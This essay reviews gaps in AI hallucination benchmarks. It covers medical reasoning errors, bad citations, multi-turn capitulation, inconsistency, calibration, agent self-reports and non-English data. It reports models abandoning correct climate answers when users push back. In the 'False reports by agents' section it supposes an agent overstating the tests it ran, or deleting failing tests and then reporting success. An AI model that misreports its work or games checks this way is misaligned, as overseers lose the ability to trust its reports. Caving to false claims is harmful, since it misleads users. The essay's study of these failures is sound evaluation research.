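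A label can record a false claim about order or cause if the text states it in words. Chiang and Lee's example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. An annotator could label the whole sentence false, but splitting it produces two true claims and discards "because". If the text only places the two facts side by side and the reader infers a cause, even a label on the whole sentence will miss the error.

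### Faulty reasoning between true statements

*Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* (HLTH, 2026) describes an informal test in which models had to explain a patient's dry cough. The patient was taking enalapril, a blood-pressure drug that can cause such a cough, but the cough had begun before the first dose. Several models still attributed the cough to the drug, and some advised stopping it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified that the cough came first, but its conclusion did not take this into account. Some models kept the same answer after a prompt to construct a timeline and challenge it.

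Most of the statements in such an answer would pass a fact-check. The patient has a cough and takes enalapril, and enalapril can cause coughs. The conclusion that enalapril caused this cough is false, but an annotator could label it as an error only by comparing it with the patient's history. A web search could make the conclusion look supported, because it would return many pages linking the drug to coughs.

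Labeling each statement separately misses bad reasoning that leads to a true conclusion. Suppose a model says that a cold caused a patient's cough, and its only reason is that colds are common. If a cold did cause the cough, both statements are true, but the second is poor evidence for the first. To catch this error, annotators must also label whether each conclusion follows from the statements before it.

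Reasoning errors may be common in models' medical outputs. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* tested 11 models, and physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of the field, advises caution because the finding comes from one study and one dataset.

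Another experiment in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* only partly supports the claim. Physicians annotated five models' answers about 20 published case reports. Hallucination rates ranged from 0.25% to 24.6% for putting events in order and from 0% to 22% for predicting a diagnosis. The paper concludes that diagnosis was the easier task. This fits the finding about time but is harder to reconcile with widespread failures of causal reasoning, because a diagnosis explains what caused the symptoms.

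*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports 59 expert-confirmed hallucinations in answers about European heart guidelines. Of these, 42% involved a wrong numerical threshold, which annotators can easily record on a single statement, and 24% involved an error in the strength or logic of a recommendation. However, the experts reviewed only cases that an automatic verifier had flagged, so the audit would undercount faulty reasoning if the verifier tends to miss it.

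Other work suggests that models can answer questions about the relevant facts correctly and still reason badly with them. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025), models averaged 91.8% on questions that tested the necessary knowledge but only 25% on the reasoning tasks. They also repeated the same errors when asked again, so SelfCheckGPT and similar methods would miss those errors.

Training a detector on labelled examples of bad reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, divide hallucinations into 11 types, including omission and self-contradiction. The type "factual inference error" covers mistakes such as confusing two people or reversing cause and effect. Their best detector distinguished hallucinated from correct outputs with 89.1% accuracy, but its F1 on this type was only 0.27, and it often labelled such errors as "no hallucination".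 Xu and colleagues mainly attribute this to its lack of background knowledge. GPT-4o inserted the errors, so the test doesn't show how common this type is in practice.

### Citations that don't support the claim

If a model makes a true statement but invents a source for it, a fact-checker who ignores the citation will label the statement true. The reader can't use the source to confirm it, yet may trust it more than an uncited statement. A real source can also be irrelevant. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* discusses a medical answer that didn't distinguish newer biphasic defibrillators, which use lower currents, from older ones. A source about one type wouldn't support advice about the other. Models that could search for documents did better but still often failed to substantiate their answers.

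Annotators can record both problems by checking whether the cited page exists and supports the sentence. Some datasets already do part of this. ClaimVerify pairs sentences from AI search engines with the pages they cite, and *HALLMARK* tests detectors on false citations. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* puts citation errors in their own category, separate from false medical facts and faulty reasoning, so a benchmark can report a bad citation even when the claim is true.

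Checking citations one by one can miss errors that combine facts about different people. Each sentence about Dick Hanley could cite a real page that supports it, so the checker would also have to notice that the pages describe two different men.

### Errors across a conversation

Most benchmarks test one answer at a time, so they don't measure how answers change when a user disagrees. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports on research, backed by UNESCO and University College London, in which all 15 models gave up accurate answers about the climate after users challenged them. A benchmark that labelled only the first answers would have recorded them as correct.

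An annotator could label the later answer false, but that label alone wouldn't show that the model had first answered correctly. A test needs both answers and a planned challenge between them. It should also include challenges to wrong answers. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by never changing its answer, even when it was wrong.

Early mistakes can also affect later advice. For example, a model might say that a visa takes six weeks when it takes ten, and later tell the user to apply six weeks before travelling. Under Factcheck-Bench's rules, an annotator who saw only the second message might set it aside because it gives advice instead of stating a fact, even though following it could make the user miss the trip. To catch this, annotators need to see the whole conversation and mark which later messages depend on the mistake. A score should also distinguish one mistake with several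 consequences from several separate mistakes.

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. In the first phase, its staff annotated the repeated responses to 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored consistency separately from factuality. A consistent chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when someone rewords the question.

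Full Fact found many reliable answers, and no model repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. Models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Some models also presented old information as current.

A single run of a benchmark can't distinguish stable answers from unstable ones. Suppose one model always answers the same 80 of 100 questions correctly, while another has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly each time. Both would score about 80% on a single run. But if the second model's answers were independent, it would have only a 21% chance of answering a given question correctly seven times in a row. Testers therefore have to repeat each question and report its results separately.

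Consistency isn't always good, because a model can repeat the same mistake every day, and it should change its answer when the facts change. In an earlier test, Full Fact (2026) asked models about false claims circulating online, both before and after it had published articles about them. Several models gave misinformation both times. To measure whether a model's answers reflect a correction, testers need to record when the correction appeared and when they asked the question.

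### Misplaced confidence

A wrong guess and a wrong claim made with complete certainty both get the label "false". *HalluScore* has a rule about wrong answers stated as fact, which can identify an overconfident sentence but can't show whether a model's confidence is generally justified.

One wrong answer given with 90% confidence is little evidence that a model is miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated model would be wrong in 10% of such cases. But if only 140 of 200 such answers are right, the model's accuracy at that confidence level is 70%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Underconfidence also matters, since a user may ignore a correct answer that contains too much hedging.

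To measure this, testers have to record each answer's confidence and label, then compare the two over many answers. If the model expresses doubt only in words, they also have to decide how much doubt a phrase such as "it seems" conveys.

### False reports by agents

AI agents use software to carry out tasks, then report what they did. Suppose an agent writes "I ran all 40 tests and they passed" when it ran only 12. No web page describes that session, so an annotator in a study like Factcheck-Bench would have to choose "not enough evidence". A system that extracts only claims it can check on the web might skip the sentence.

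A true-or-false label would be enough for an agent's claims about its own actions if the annotator had a record of those actions. RAGTruth, TRIVIA+ and Factcheck-Bench don't contain such records because their models were only writing text. The record has to come from the software that ran the commands, since an agent could misreport its actions in its own log.

Annotators who check only what the agent wrote can miss misleading reports, even with a complete record of its actions. An agent could delete the failing tests, run the rest and truthfully report that all remaining tests passed. To catch this, annotators would need to compare the report with a list of actions that the user should hear about, much as GAMUT compares an answer with a list of facts. They would also need to inspect the finished work, because a log can show that a command ran without showing that it had the intended effect.

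### Languages other than English

Most of the datasets discussed so far are in English, so even ordinary false statements in other languages often go untested. *Halluverse-M³* (Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier hallucination datasets and lists only two as multilingual. Its benchmark contains answers to questions and summaries of dialogues in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.

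The original texts are all in English. Google Translate translated them into the other languages, and native speakers removed translations with errors or unnatural wording. A language model then inserted one error into each text by changing a name, changing a relationship or adding an unsupported statement. Two native speakers of each language checked the results.

Models detected errors best in English and worst in Hindi. They may be weaker in Hindi, but the data could also contribute. Annotators agreed less in Hindi (kappa 0.74) than in English (0.83). Inserting errors also caused grammatical mistakes more often in Hindi and Turkish, especially when the model inserting them changed a relationship. Abdaljalil and colleagues excluded the ungrammatical examples, which left fewer relationship errors in both languages.

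Translated questions also reflect what English-language researchers chose to ask, so they are unlikely to cover many of the local laws, public figures or news events that a Hindi or Turkish speaker might ask about. Native speakers would need to collect questions in their own languages and label the errors in models' answers. The same true-or-false labels would work, but annotators would need reliable local sources to check the answers against.
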